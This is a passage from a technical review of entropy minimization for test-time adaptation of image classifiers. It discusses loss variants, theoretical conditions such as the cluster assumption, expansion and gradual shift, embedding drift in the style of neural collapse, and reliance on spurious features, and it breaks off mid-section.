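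Both versions fail in the six-point example after the shift of 0.6, because the confident members of class B keep driving the updates until the model assigns every point to class B. Mummadi and colleagues prevent this kind of failure with an extra term that keeps the predicted-class distribution close to uniform. They also freeze the network's top layers, because otherwise the model could keep lowering the loss just by increasing its logits.

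They tested the losses on a ResNet-50 at the highest severity of ImageNet-C, where the unadapted model averaged 18.0% accuracy. In the second row of this table, entropy has the same two safeguards as the ratio losses, but the ratio losses also used a different optimizer.

| Loss | After 1 pass | After 5 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (Tent) | 46.4% | 39.9% |
| Entropy with both safeguards | 47.6% | 47.8% |
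| Hard ratio | 51.2% | 53.0% |
| Soft ratio | 51.9% | 53.1% |

The safeguards account for much of the difference after five passes, and the ratio losses add about five more points. But on clean ImageNet images, where there is no shift to correct, adapting with the ratio losses reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 2.5 points. Entropy reduced it less, probably because the model was already confident and the gradients were small.

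A more recent comparison suggests that the benefit depends on how the data change over time. Ma and colleagues dropped the second part of entropy, which leaves a loss whose pull on the top logit approaches 1 when the model is confident. This helped their ResNet-50 but not their vision transformer on separate corruptions, and helped both when the corruptions followed one another without a reset. In that second setting, accuracy rose from 31.2% to 36.1% for the ResNet-50, which entropy had left slightly worse than the unadapted model, and from 58.6% to 63.0% for the transformer.

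### Labels from a separate teacher

Many current methods take their labels from a second, slower-moving copy of the model. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes a design in which both copies start from the source model. Gradient descent updates the main model, and the second copy, called the anchor, is a running average of the main model's past parameters. The anchor's labels differ from the main model's predictions, so training on fixed soft labels now produces a nonzero gradient. This gradient pulls the main model toward the anchor, which lowers the main model's confidence whenever the anchor is less certain.

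Tomar, Vray and colleagues (2023), in *TeSLA*, changed the loss so that a fixed soft label also increases confidence. They swapped the label and the prediction in the cross-entropy, giving −Σ_c p_c log y_c, where y is the teacher's label. This equals the entropy of p plus a penalty for moving away from the teacher, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and y. Descent changes logit i in proportion to

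p_i (log y_i − Σ_j p_j log y_j)

When the teacher and student agree, the penalty pushes the student exactly as entropy does, even though the label is fixed. When they disagree, it pushes the student back toward the teacher.

Tomar and colleagues compared the two orders on VisDA-C, where the unadapted model had an average accuracy of 48.5%. Over several passes, the ordinary cross-entropy raised accuracy by 16.6 points and the swapped version raised it by 23.1. Adding a term that encourages varied predictions brought the swapped loss to 72.3%. Averaging the teacher's labels over altered copies of each image and over similar images then raised accuracy to 81.6%, a larger gain than swapping the order had given.

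Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly keeps entropy or soft labels and changes how strongly each input contributes. Maharana and colleagues warn that errors in the model's own labels accumulate when the data keep changing, and list an energy-based loss as an alternative with more stable gradients under severe shifts. Amin and Kim (2025), in *The Over-Certainty Phenomenon in Modern Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, adjust the confidence of the pseudo-labels using the model's entropy and the size of its logits. This improved calibration but left accuracy about the same, so their labels are mainly useful when the probabilities need to be trustworthy.

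Other recent losses can push an input away from its current top class. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) minimizes entropy for inputs whose predictions seem likely to be correct and maximizes it for those that seem likely to be wrong. A prediction counts as probably correct if it stays the same when the image is altered superficially but changes when the image's content is altered.

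*CLIPTTA* (2025), a method for models that match images with captions, compares each image with the predicted captions of the whole batch. The gradient for one image can therefore point toward a class that the model predicted for other images, which neither a hard label nor the image's own entropy can do. This requires a varied batch, because the gradient fades to zero as one class comes to dominate. *CLIPTTA* presents the fading gradient as a safeguard, since it slows adaptation before the model can assign every image to that class.

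## What must survive the shift for lower entropy to mean fewer errors?

Lowering entropy can reduce errors if three conditions still hold after the shift. Target inputs of the same class must lie together in one or more groups, few inputs can lie between groups of different classes, and the source model must classify most of each group correctly. The first two conditions are the cluster assumption applied to the target data. The third takes the place of the labeled examples used in semi-supervised learning, which aren't available in test-time adaptation.

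Fog could violate any of these conditions. If it moves the features of all cat photographs by about the same amount, the cats still form a group and the model only has to move its boundary. If it hides the details that distinguish cats from dogs, the two groups merge and there is no gap for the boundary to move into. If it moves the cat features to where the dog features used to be, both groups are intact, but the model labels most of the cats as dogs, and making it more confident makes this worse.

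The notation for stating this formally comes from two papers on self-training, *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) and *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021). Let T_1, …, T_m be the groups of target inputs, g*(x) the true class of x, and g_0(x) the class the source model predicts for x.

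- **Groups:** g*(x) = y_i for every x in T_i.
- **Separation:** the probability that some small change to x alters g*(x) is at most μ, a number close to zero.
- **Majority:** within T_i, g_0(x) = y_i is more frequent than g_0(x) = k, for every other class k, by at least γ > 0.

The majority condition is weak. A model that labels 45% of a group of cats "cat", 30% "dog" and 25% "fox" satisfies it with γ = 0.15.

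In the six-point example, every shift leaves both classes intact and the gap between them one unit wide. The shifts differ only in whether the source model still classifies most of class A correctly. It gets two of the three members right after a shift of 0.6, where adaptation succeeds, and one of three after a shift of 1.2, where adaptation fails. However, adaptation starts to fail just before the middle member crosses the boundary, while the majority is still correct. The conditions therefore describe when the target data contain enough information to correct the model, but entropy minimization can still fail to use that information.

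### Why clusters alone do not suffice

Suppose the target data form four equally large round clouds centered at (±1, ±1), each with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The two clouds on the right belong to one class and the two on the left to the other. The classifier has a straight boundary that can only rotate about the origin, and the scale of its logits is fixed.

The best boundary is vertical and has a 2% error rate. A horizontal boundary separates the top clouds from the bottom clouds just as cleanly and has the same entropy, but it is wrong half the time. Gradient descent on the entropy turns the boundary away from the two nearest clouds, so the outcome depends on the boundary's initial tilt.

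| | Starts 30° from vertical | Starts 60° from vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before adaptation | 12% | 39% |
| Boundary ends up | vertical | horizontal |
| Errors after adaptation | 2% | 50% |

The change happens at 45°, where the boundary passes through the centers of two clouds. Beyond that angle, the model misclassifies most of those two clouds, and turning the boundary away from them puts the rest on the wrong side too. At 60° the model still classifies 61% of all inputs correctly, so being better than chance overall is not enough. It is enough in Wang and Wibisono's theorem with the squared loss because their data consist of two mirror-image clouds, so a linear model that is better than chance overall gets most of each cloud right.

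### Many classifiers, one entropy

*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* proves in general that entropy cannot distinguish between such solutions. Its lemma is that H(σ(z)) = H(σ(−z)) for every logit gap z, where σ is the two-class softmax. This holds because flipping the sign of z changes the probability p to 1 − p, and the entropy formula is symmetric in the two. Entropy therefore depends on how far an input is from the decision boundary, but not on which side it is on.

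The proposition below compares two parameter settings that are both very confident on every target input but give opposite answers on some subset S. Both have entropy close to zero, so minimizing entropy can't distinguish them. With two classes, exactly one setting is right on each input in S.

For example, suppose two models adapt to the same 100 images and both end with a logit gap of 5 or −5 on every image, which gives an average entropy of 0.04. They agree on 80 images, of which they get 70 right, and disagree on 20. If the first model is right on 15 of those 20, the second is right on 5, and their accuracies are 85% and 75%. The accuracies are equal only if each model gets exactly half of the disputed images right. (The proposition states this exception differently, exempting subsets in which all inputs share one true label, but in that case the models can differ by the whole of S.)

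Reordering the class probabilities doesn't change their entropy. With ten classes, there are about 3.6 million ways to rename the classes, and none of them changes the entropy of any prediction.

Because entropy doesn't measure whether predictions are correct, the result depends on where gradient descent starts and what path it takes. In the *DeYO* runs on blurred images, different paths led to nearly the same entropy but accuracies up to 12 percentage points apart. The shared starting point did limit the damage, since every run improved on the unadapted vision transformer's accuracy of 27.1%.

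The paper's remedy is to keep several copies of the normalization parameters, adapt each one separately, and average their predictions. An additional term keeps the copies from converging on the same solution. One version of this term favors different predictions, another pushes the copies' parameters apart while holding them near the source values, and a third favors copies that respond to different features of the input.

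A single *DeYO* run of the transformer averaged 60.6% accuracy on ImageNet-C images arriving one at a time. Averaging the copies gave 62.2%, and adding a term that rewarded different predictions raised this to 63.4%. The gain was largest on the blurred images, where accuracy rose from 38.4% to 54.8% and the variation between seeds fell from 4.8 points to 0.2.

Averaging several adapted copies of a model helps if the copies make different mistakes, but it adds no information about which class a group of images belongs to. On foggy images whose class mix kept changing, an unadapted ResNet-50 was right 33.6% of the time and a single *DeYO* run 1.0%. Plain averaging reached 1.4%, and the best version of averaging only 15.8%, because most of the copies had failed in the same way.

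### Gradual shift

If the starting model decides the outcome, a large shift is easier to handle in small steps, because the model can stay mostly right throughout. In the six-point example, minimizing entropy fails after a single shift of 1.2, but after a shift of 0.6 the boundary settles in the middle of the gap. A second shift of 0.6 then puts the model in the same position as the first did, so the boundary moves to 1.2 and the model classifies all six points correctly.

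Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a version of this for self-training with hard labels. At each step, the current model labels the new data and a new linear model trains on those labels until it fits them as well as it can. The model's weights have length at most R, so moving an input by a distance ρ changes its score by at most ρR. Kumar and colleagues assume that:

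- some linear classifier does well at every step, though it can be a different one each time
- no input has to move farther than ρ to turn one step's distribution for its class into the next, and ρ is less than 1/R, the margin that the model tries to keep between the boundary and the data
- the proportions of the classes stay the same.

The error measure is the ramp loss, which is 1 for any wrong prediction, falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the score of a correct prediction rises from 0 to 1, and stays at 0 for higher scores.

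The bound follows from two observations. If the old model gets an input wrong after it has moved, its score before the move was at most ρR on the correct side, so its loss was already at least 1 − ρR. If the old model's average loss was L, then at most a fraction L/(1 − ρR) of its new labels are wrong. Each wrong label can change the loss on that input by at most 1, and this counts twice: the best classifier fits the wrong labels badly, and the new model may fit them well. With unlimited unlabeled data, the new model's loss is therefore at most

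2L / (1 − ρR) + α*

where α* is the loss of the best linear classifier on the new data. With n unlabeled inputs there is an additional term that shrinks like 1/√n.

If each input moves by a tenth of the margin, the loss can grow by a factor of 2.2 per step. With separable classes and a starting loss of 0.1%, the bound is about 5% after five steps and about 60% after eight, which is too high to be useful. With separable classes and unlimited data, a model that starts with zero loss keeps zero loss. Kumar and colleagues constructed a case in which the loss grows exponentially, so no better bound holds for this procedure under these assumptions alone. Niu and colleagues report that later analysis improved the dependence on the number of steps by using the total shift accumulated along the way. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), one such follow-up, defines the same procedure for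 classifiers in general.

Nothing comparable holds without the intermediate data. Kumar and colleagues give an example where a classifier is perfect on the source data and wrong on every input two steps later, although the classes remain perfectly separable. Self-training directly on the final data leaves it wrong on every input. Similarly, suppose two flocks of sheep start on opposite sides of a fence post and walk until both are on the same side, or one stands where the other was. We could not identify the flocks from a photograph taken afterwards, but we could from a film of the walk.

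They tested this on artificial Gaussian clouds, on handwritten digits gradually rotated by up to 60 degrees, and on American high school portraits from 1905 to 1973, classified by gender. The digit and portrait tests used a small neural network. The table gives accuracy on the final data.

| | Gaussian clouds | Rotating digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
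| Self-training on the final data only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabeled data at once | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Self-training step by step | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

Whether self-training works depends on how far individual inputs move. In another test with digits, Kumar and colleagues replaced the gradual rotation with a gradual mixture, in which a growing share of the images were rotated by 55 to 60 degrees and the rest hardly at all. Each dataset differed only slightly from the one before, but each rotated image had made the whole jump at once. Step-by-step self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, about the same as direct self-training.

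The margin theorem concerns hard labels and the ramp loss, so it applies to entropy only by analogy. A second theorem in the same paper covers any loss that depends only on the size of the score and falls as the score grows, as two-class entropy does. It assumes that each class is a single round Gaussian cloud. If the starting weights are within a distance of 1/4 of the best direction (about 14 degrees for weights of length 1), and the clouds move at each step by no more than a quarter of their minimum distance from the midpoint, the model recovers the best classifier at every step, so errors don't accumulate. The proof assumes unlimited data and an algorithm that always finds the lowest loss near the current weights. Kumar and colleagues did not show that gradient descent does this.

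### Expansion: how correct neighbors outvote a mistake

Linear models and round clouds of data are unrealistic assumptions for photographs. Wei and colleagues replaced them with a condition called expansion, which describes how well connected each class is. Two inputs are neighbors if small changes, such as a crop or a slight perturbation, can turn both into the same input. A class expands by a factor c if every sufficiently small part of it, together with that part's neighbors, holds at least c times as much probability as the part alone.

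Suppose the source model mislabels 10% of a class, c is 6, and one patch of mislabeled images makes up 5% of the class. The patch and its neighbors then make up at least 30%. Since only 10% of the class is mislabeled, at least 20% of the class consists of correctly labeled neighbors. A classifier that must give neighbors the same label has to either change its answer on the 5% or get the 20% wrong as well. Fitting the source model's labels as closely as possible favors changing the 5%.

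Their theorem concerns a classifier trained on hard pseudo-labels with a penalty for treating neighbors differently. The pseudo-labels must be wrong on less than a third of every class, and the expansion factor must exceed 3. The trained classifier's error is then at most

2/(c − 1) × (pseudo-label error) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

where c is the expansion factor or one divided by the highest pseudo-label error in any class, whichever is smaller. With 10% errors in each class and an expansion factor of 6, the bound is 4% plus 2.4μ. At c = 3 the first term equals the pseudo-label error, so the guarantee disappears.

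Wei and colleagues proved that mixtures of Gaussian clouds, and smoothly distorted versions of them, satisfy the condition. It is hard to check for real photographs because even similar photographs in a dataset are too far apart to be neighbors. Wei and colleagues instead searched the output of BigGAN, an image generator, and found correctly classified neighbors close to misclassified images. The nearest images in a set of 100,000 generated ones were much farther from the misclassified images than these neighbors were. This supports the condition for generated images but doesn't measure c.

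A class made of disconnected pieces violates the assumption. Suppose 80% of the dogs are Labradors and 20% are poodles, with nothing in between, and the source model labels every poodle a sheep. The error is below a third, but the poodles' only neighbors are other poodles, so correct labels can't spread to them. A classifier can give all neighbors the same label and still misclassify every poodle. Entropy minimization has the same weakness, because a separate group with a consistent wrong label already has low entropy.

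In the same paper, Wei and colleagues dropped the pseudo-labels and kept only the penalty, along with a requirement that every predicted class be large enough. The classifier then finds the right groups, with an error of a few times μ, but may give them the wrong class names. The shape of the data can therefore reveal the groups, but the names have to come from the source model, which agrees with the underspecification result.

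Entropy minimization has no explicit penalty for giving neighboring inputs different predictions. Shared parameters tend to move the predictions for similar inputs together, but nobody has shown that this effect is strong enough to replace the penalty. The theorem also describes the optimal solution of the training problem, whereas test-time adaptation takes a few small steps from the source model.

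### New subpopulations

Cai and colleagues allow each class to consist of many groups and the mix of groups to change. In an example they take from earlier work, the class "vehicle" is half cars and half motorcycles in the source data but 10% cars and 90% motorcycles in the target data. The target data can also contain groups absent from the source. For example, the source dogs might be poodles and the target dogs Labradors.

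They pair each source group with a target group of the same class and require expansion within each pair, so that a chain of similar images connects the poodles to the Labradors. The source model must satisfy the majority condition on the poodles, but it can be wrong on every Labrador. The method chooses the classifier that agrees best with the source model on the source data, among those that almost always treat neighbors alike on both datasets. Its target error is at most

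max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) × 8rμ/γ

where r is the largest factor by which any group's share grows. For the vehicles r is 1.8. If c is 1.5 and γ is 0.5, the bound is 144μ, so it guarantees an error below 10% only if fewer than about 7 inputs in 10,000 lie close to another class. The source model's error appears only through γ, so in principle a poor source model can produce a nearly perfect target classifier, provided that the groups are separated well enough.

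The experiment used ENTITY-30, a benchmark of broad image classes whose subclasses differ between source and target. Cai and colleagues started from features learned without labels by an earlier method, which they chose because it places similar images close together. A classifier trained only on the source data had 56.7% accuracy on the target data. FixMatch, which trains a model to give heavily altered images the same label as lightly altered ones, reached 72.6%. Two methods that match the overall distributions of source and target features reached 61.0% and 64.0%.

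The assumption fails if nothing connects the poodles to the Labradors, or if the Labradors lie closer to the sheep. Cai and colleagues show that a third set of unlabeled images can supply a missing connection, much like the intermediate steps of a gradual shift.

Cai and colleagues' method needs the source inputs during training, and test-time adaptation doesn't have them. A batch containing only Labradors has no poodles from which the correct label could spread. A model that adapts by minimizing entropy must therefore already satisfy the majority condition on the target groups, while their method requires it only on the source groups.

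### Theory for entropy itself

Wei and colleagues describe entropy minimization as closely related to pseudo-labeling and, in some settings, equivalent to it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, proved one such equivalence for linear models with two classes. If a model assigns new hard labels after every gradient step and trains with the exponential loss, its updates are identical to those from minimizing e^(−|z|), where z is the model's score. Chen and colleagues use this function as a stand-in for entropy because both are highest at the decision boundary and fall with distance from it. Their main theorem concerns data with a spurious feature and requires separated classes and a fairly accurate starting model.

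The stand-in for entropy, e^(−|z|), has its largest gradient near the decision boundary, where the gradient of entropy falls to zero, so it fails in the six-point example for the same reason as hard labels. Results for hard labels that are updated at every step therefore apply exactly to e^(−|z|) but only approximately to entropy.

More recent work states the requirement in terms of gradients. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, analyze any adaptation loss ψ that needs no labels and assume that, for all parameters near the starting model,

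∇ψ · ∇ℓ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ

where ℓ is the average true loss, α is positive, and ζ allows for some disagreement. Apart from that allowance, a step that lowers the adaptation loss must also lower the true loss. At the starting point of the six-point example, the assumption holds after the shift of 0.6, with ζ = 0 and α up to about 0.2. After the shift of 1.2, the two gradients have opposite signs, and with ζ = 0 no positive α works.

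Zhou and colleagues prove lower and upper bounds on the number of batches a model needs to recover after a shift, and the two bounds grow at the same rate. They measure recovery against the model with the lowest adaptation loss near the starting point, not the most accurate model. If the nearest entropy minimum puts a whole group in the wrong class, a model that reaches it still counts as recovered.

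They also assume that the adaptation loss is strongly convex near the start, meaning it curves upward like a bowl. Entropy often isn't strongly convex, since a two-class prediction's entropy curves downward whenever its logit gap is below 1.54. In the six-point example after the shift of 0.6, the total entropy curves downward at the starting boundary, but gradient descent from there still corrects the error.

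## What happens inside a network while its entropy falls?

Tent leaves a network's final layer frozen, so a prediction can change only if the network's embedding of the image changes. An embedding is the list of numbers that the network computes for an image just before the final layer turns it into logits. Press and colleagues tracked these embeddings through long runs of entropy minimization. The embeddings formed tighter clusters both while accuracy rose and after it started to fall, but the clusters stayed near the embeddings of clean images only while accuracy rose.

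### Adapting only on mistakes

Tent still improves accuracy when it adapts only on images that the model initially got wrong. Press and colleagues found this in a series of tests of how much the gain depends on correctly classified images.

They split ImageNet images corrupted with Gaussian noise at severity 3 into an adaptation set and a held-out test set. They then made seven reduced copies of the adaptation set, each leaving out every image whose correct class was among the model's top k predictions, for k = 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50. They ran Tent for 1,000 steps on each copy.

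| Images left out of adaptation | Accuracy gain on held-out images |
|---|---|
| None | 12.38 points |
| Correct class ranked first | 10.50 points |
| Correct class in the top ten | 7.88 points |

The first exclusion removed 45% of the images, including most of the confident ones. Given the average entropies reported earlier (1.85 for the removed images and 2.84 for all of them), the remaining images must have averaged about 3.65, roughly the entropy of a uniform prediction over 38 classes. Adapting on them still gave 85% of the full gain. Removing low-entropy images, whether or not the model classified them correctly, also made little difference.

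Entropy minimization can therefore work without confident correct predictions, at least on this noise. Those predictions may still help, since the gain shrinks as more of them are removed, but it could also shrink because fewer images remain to learn from.

It is less clear how a model can learn from wrong predictions. The predictions were all wrong only at the start, and once the first steps correct some of them, these can act as correct examples for the other images. Many mistakes are also near misses. A model that becomes more confident that a husky is a malamute is still learning to separate dogs from trucks. But almost two thirds of the gain remains after the top-ten exclusion, which removes most near misses. The noise may also distort all images in similar ways, so that making predictions clearer for one class helps with others. The experiment did not separate these possibilities.

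New normalization statistics probably don't explain the gain. In *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an unadapted ResNet-50 correctly classified 27.6% of images with this noise. The model in the exclusion experiment got 45% right before any gradient step, which suggests that it was already using statistics from the noisy images.

The result may not hold for severe shifts, where adapting to uncertain images can greatly reduce accuracy. Niu and colleagues adapted a vision transformer to a mixture of all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity. Plain entropy minimization reached 16.5% accuracy, and skipping the high-entropy images raised it to 55.2%.

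### Measuring clusters and drift

Press and colleagues followed a ResNet-50 through 50,000 steps of Tent on ImageNet-C and two similar collections of corrupted ImageNet images, which together contain 185 test sets. ImageNet has many nearly identical classes, so they measured embeddings only for 16 classes covering about 20% of the images.

At each stage they sorted the embeddings into 16 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that alternates between assigning each point to the nearest cluster center and moving each center to the average of its points. They measured the quality of the clusters with the silhouette score. For image i, let a_i be its average distance to the other images in its cluster and b_i its average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. Then

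s_i = (b_i − a_i) / max(a_i, b_i)

and the score is the average of s_i over all images. An image at an average distance of 4 from its own cluster and 5 from the next has a score of 0.2. If adaptation cuts the first distance to 2, its score rises to 0.6.

The other measure, Shift distance, measures how far the clusters are from where the model normally puts each class. They averaged the embeddings of clean images in each class, using ImageNet's validation set as a stand-in for the training data. They paired each cluster center with a different class average, choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance. Shift distance is the average distance within these pairs.

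### The two phases

They divided each run into a first and a second phase at the step where accuracy peaked, which differed between test sets.

| | First phase (accuracy rises) | Second phase (accuracy falls) |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | rises | rises |
| Shift distance | barely changes, sometimes falls | grows substantially |
| Correlation with the change in accuracy | +0.70 for the silhouette score | −0.79 for Shift distance |

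The silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases across both phases, so minimizing entropy regularly tightens clusters. Tighter clusters alone can't explain the gains in accuracy.

Press and colleagues conclude that tightening the clusters helps only while they stay close to the training embeddings. This makes sense for a frozen final layer, because training placed its boundaries between the source model's embeddings of the classes. If the embedding of a dog image moves closer to those of other dogs, in the usual region for dogs, the image becomes easier to classify. If the whole cluster moves elsewhere, the same boundaries may assign it to another class.

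### Why the clusters tighten

The final layer computes the logit of class i as w_i·h + b_i, where h is the embedding, w_i a vector of weights for the class, and b_i a constant. If gradient descent on the entropy could move h directly, it would change it in proportion to

Σ_i p_i (z_i − z̄) w_i

where p_i (z_i − z̄) is the pull on each logit derived earlier. This moves the embedding toward the weight vectors of classes with above-average logits and away from the others. Two images with the same leading class and similar rivals get pushed in nearly the same direction, so they gather.

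Tent can move embeddings only indirectly, such as by scaling channels. Suppose a network has two channels and computes the logit gap between cat and dog as z = γ_1 s + γ_2 n. The channel s is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, while n is noise from the corruption, equally often +0.5 and −0.5 in both classes. Both scales start at 1, so the cats have z = 1.5 and 0.5 and the dogs −0.5 and −1.5. Summed over these four images, the entropy gradient has magnitude 0.68 for γ_1 and 0.11 for γ_2. Gradient descent increases both scales, but γ_1 initially grows about six times as fast. Once γ_1 reaches about 1.6, γ_2 starts to shrink, because the images closest to the boundary now have the largest gradients, and shrinking γ_2 moves them away from it. As γ_1 grows relative to γ_2, the cats move closer together relative to their distance from the dogs.

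If the noise is ±1.5 instead, it outweighs the class signal and half of the predictions are wrong. The pulls are then 0.12 on γ_1 and 0.88 on γ_2, so the embeddings cluster by noise rather than by class. In both cases the clusters become clearer and the entropy falls.

### The likeness to neural collapse

Press and colleagues compare this tightening to neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It appears when training continues after a network already classifies all its training examples correctly. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, list its four properties:

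- The embeddings of each class shrink toward their average.
- The class averages spread out as far as possible at equal angles, which for three classes means 120 degrees apart.
- Each class average lines up with that class's weight vector in the final layer.
- Classifying an image amounts to picking the nearest class average.

Entropy minimization likewise brings the embeddings in a cluster together and pushes the cluster centers apart. The difference is in what determines the groups. In training, true labels do, so an image of a cat always moves toward the other cats. In adaptation, the model's own predictions do, and a cat that the model takes for a dog can move toward the dogs. (Neural collapse is also unrelated to the collapse in which a model assigns nearly every input to one class.)

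In an appendix, Press and colleagues explain the two phases by comparing entropy minimization to Expectation-Maximization, a classical clustering algorithm. That algorithm alternates between estimating which cluster each point belongs to and updating the clusters to fit these estimates. In a network, the predictions correspond to the first step and the gradient update to the second, and the starting clusters come from the source model.

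Unlike the ordinary algorithm, which leaves the data where they are, adaptation also moves the embeddings. A simulation with artificial Gaussian clouds whose points could move illustrates this. When the cluster centers started in the right places, the points settled into the correct groups. When the centers were displaced, the clusters looked good at first but later mixed points from different classes. This agrees with the majority condition from the previous section, since the starting assignment decides which clusters form. The simulation is an analogy, though, and doesn't prove that a network behaves this way.

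### How strong the evidence is

Both correlations are computed across test sets, so they don't show that tightening raises accuracy or that drift lowers it. A badly clustered test set may have more room to improve in both clustering and accuracy. In the second phase, runs that peak early have more steps left in which to drift and lose accuracy, which could produce a strong correlation even if neither caused the other. The 185 test sets are also not independent, since many use the same corruption at different severities.

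Neither the silhouette score nor the Shift distance measures whether the right images are in each cluster. If the cats and dogs swapped places, both measures would stay the same, but both classes would be wrong. Other clustering research is mixed on how far to trust a silhouette score computed without labels. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) found that for pretrained networks, the score correlates highly with how well the clusters match the true classes. But *Breaking the Reclustering Barrier in Centroid-based Deep Clustering* (2024) reports a case with traffic signs in which the score was higher for the less accurate of two methods when computed from their predicted clusters, and higher for the more accurate one when computed from the true labels. Entropy minimization carries a similar risk because it sharpens the model's own groupings.

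Shift distance has another weakness if it uses raw embeddings, as its description suggests. Doubling the length of every embedding doubles the logits, apart from the constants b_i, and leaves nearly every answer the same. The silhouette score doesn't change either, but the clusters move far from the class averages. The experiments with rescaled logits showed that much of the fall in entropy in a real network comes from larger logits, so some of the measured drift may be harmless growth in embedding length.

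The measurements also come from one architecture and 16 classes. Press and colleagues used transformers only to test a way of estimating accuracy from changed predictions. The second phase doesn't always occur. They report that Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not decline even after 100 million images.

### Later tests, including transformers

Niu and colleagues found a similar sequence with different measures, in a ResNet-50 that uses group normalization (which doesn't depend on the batch) and in a vision transformer. Their first measure, redundancy, is high when the numbers in the embedding rise and fall together across images. The second, inequity, is high when the final layer confidently assigns a batch's average embedding to one class, even though an average over many classes shouldn't resemble any single class.

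Under moderate noise, both measures stayed stable in the ResNet-50, and redundancy fell steadily in the transformer. At the highest severity, redundancy held steady in the ResNet-50 and fell in the transformer while accuracy improved, then rose sharply when the model collapsed. This supports the idea that a successful phase is followed by a failing one. But inequity grew quickly from the beginning, while accuracy was still rising, so the second phase may start during the first, with damage building up before accuracy falls.

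Adaptation can also leave parts of the embedding almost unused. When Niu and colleagues used Tent to adapt the group-normalized ResNet-50 to severe Gaussian noise, the share of numbers in its embedding with an average size below 0.01 rose from 0.9% to 32.7%.

They also tested the link by adding a penalty on redundancy to their earlier method. On severe Gaussian noise with images arriving in class order, this raised accuracy from 33.1% to 41.7%. The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the structure of the embeddings matters, although the penalty may also help in other ways.

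Chen and colleagues studied individual images instead of clusters. They measured the distance between an image's embedding and each class's weight vector after scaling both to length 1, so growth in the embeddings doesn't affect the distance. On corrupted ImageNet images, misclassified embeddings lay far from the true class's weight vector and closer to the predicted class's. This is partly true by definition, because the predicted class is the one whose weights best match the embedding. The gap also widened as the corruption grew more severe, which is more informative.

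They then trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-C at the highest severity to move embeddings toward the weight vectors of likely classes. This loss alone gave 53.2% accuracy, compared with 51.1% for entropy alone and 54.8% for both together. The similar results suggest that the two losses have similar effects, as the formula for the embedding's movement predicts. The full method, which also filters and reweights the images, reached 66.5%.

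Kang and Guo dispute that the failures come from drift over a long adaptation. They studied CLIP-like models, which classify an image by comparing its embedding with embeddings of class names. Before adaptation began, Gaussian noise alone had crowded CLIP's image embeddings together, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.79 to 0.92. Tent then collapsed the model's predictions into a single class within one pass through the CIFAR-10 test images. Nielen and colleagues agree that entropy minimization tightens clusters, but they too trace the failure to a shift that had already merged classes.

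Kang and Guo's method spread the embeddings out again. On the corruptions where Tent collapsed, it lowered CLIP's average similarity to 0.68 and raised accuracy from 43.7% to 70.2%. That similarity was well below its level on clean images, so adaptation can work without restoring the embeddings' original arrangement. It probably matters more that each class stays in the region the classifier assigns to it.

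Hwang and colleagues came closest to preventing drift directly. Before test data arrive, they use the source model to generate one artificial image per class, then compute a fixed target point for each class from these images and the final layer. During adaptation, their method turns selected embeddings toward the direction of their predicted class and penalizes those that grow too long. It also keeps one image per predicted class in memory and regularly pulls each image's embedding back to the target point for its class.

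In 100 runs on fog images, this method never collapsed, whereas recent alternatives collapsed in up to two thirds of them. With a ResNet-50 and images arriving one at a time in random order, it reached 59.0% accuracy on fog, compared with 1.5% for Tent. These results show that a model can adapt successfully while its embeddings stay tied to positions fixed by the source model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of drift, because the method also resets the model when it detects a collapse and doesn't minimize entropy.

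## Does it remove reliance on a spurious feature or strengthen it?

Entropy minimization can do either. If a model relies mainly on the features that determine the class, lowering entropy tends to shrink its use of a spurious feature. If it relies mainly on the spurious feature, lowering entropy strengthens that reliance and makes the resulting mistakes more confident.

In the two-channel network from the previous section, clusters formed by class when the random noise was weak and by noise when it was strong. A spurious feature is harder to deal with than noise because the model learned to use it during training. For example, a classifier trained on photographs in which waterbirds usually appear over water will treat water as evidence of a waterbird.

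### A linear model with a useless cue

Chen and colleagues (2020), who used e^(−|z|) in place of entropy, studied the case where the spurious feature gives no information about the class in the target data. Their example is predicting whether people will reoffend. Race might be correlated with reoffending in a labeled dataset because of how the cases were selected, but not in the population as a whole.

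Each input has two parts, x₁ and x₂. The signal x₁ determines the label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The spurious feature x₂ goes with the label in the source data, but in the target data it is Gaussian noise with mean zero, independent of both y and x₁. The classifier's score is

z = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

and its sign gives the predicted class. The algorithm starts from the source weights, takes gradient steps on the average of e^(−|z|) over unlabeled target inputs, and rescales the weights to length 1 after every step, so that descent can't lower the loss just by enlarging them.

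The goal is w₂ = 0. It is surprising that the algorithm could reach this, because the loss contains no labels and doesn't distinguish x₁ from x₂. The result also holds if a rotation mixes x₁ and x₂, so the spurious feature doesn't need to be a separate coordinate.

### Why a useless cue costs entropy

For target inputs with the same signal x₁, the signal contributes the same amount, μ = w₁·x₁, to every score. The spurious feature adds a different random amount to each score, so the scores spread out around μ. Shrinking the spurious feature's weight, w₂, narrows the spread.

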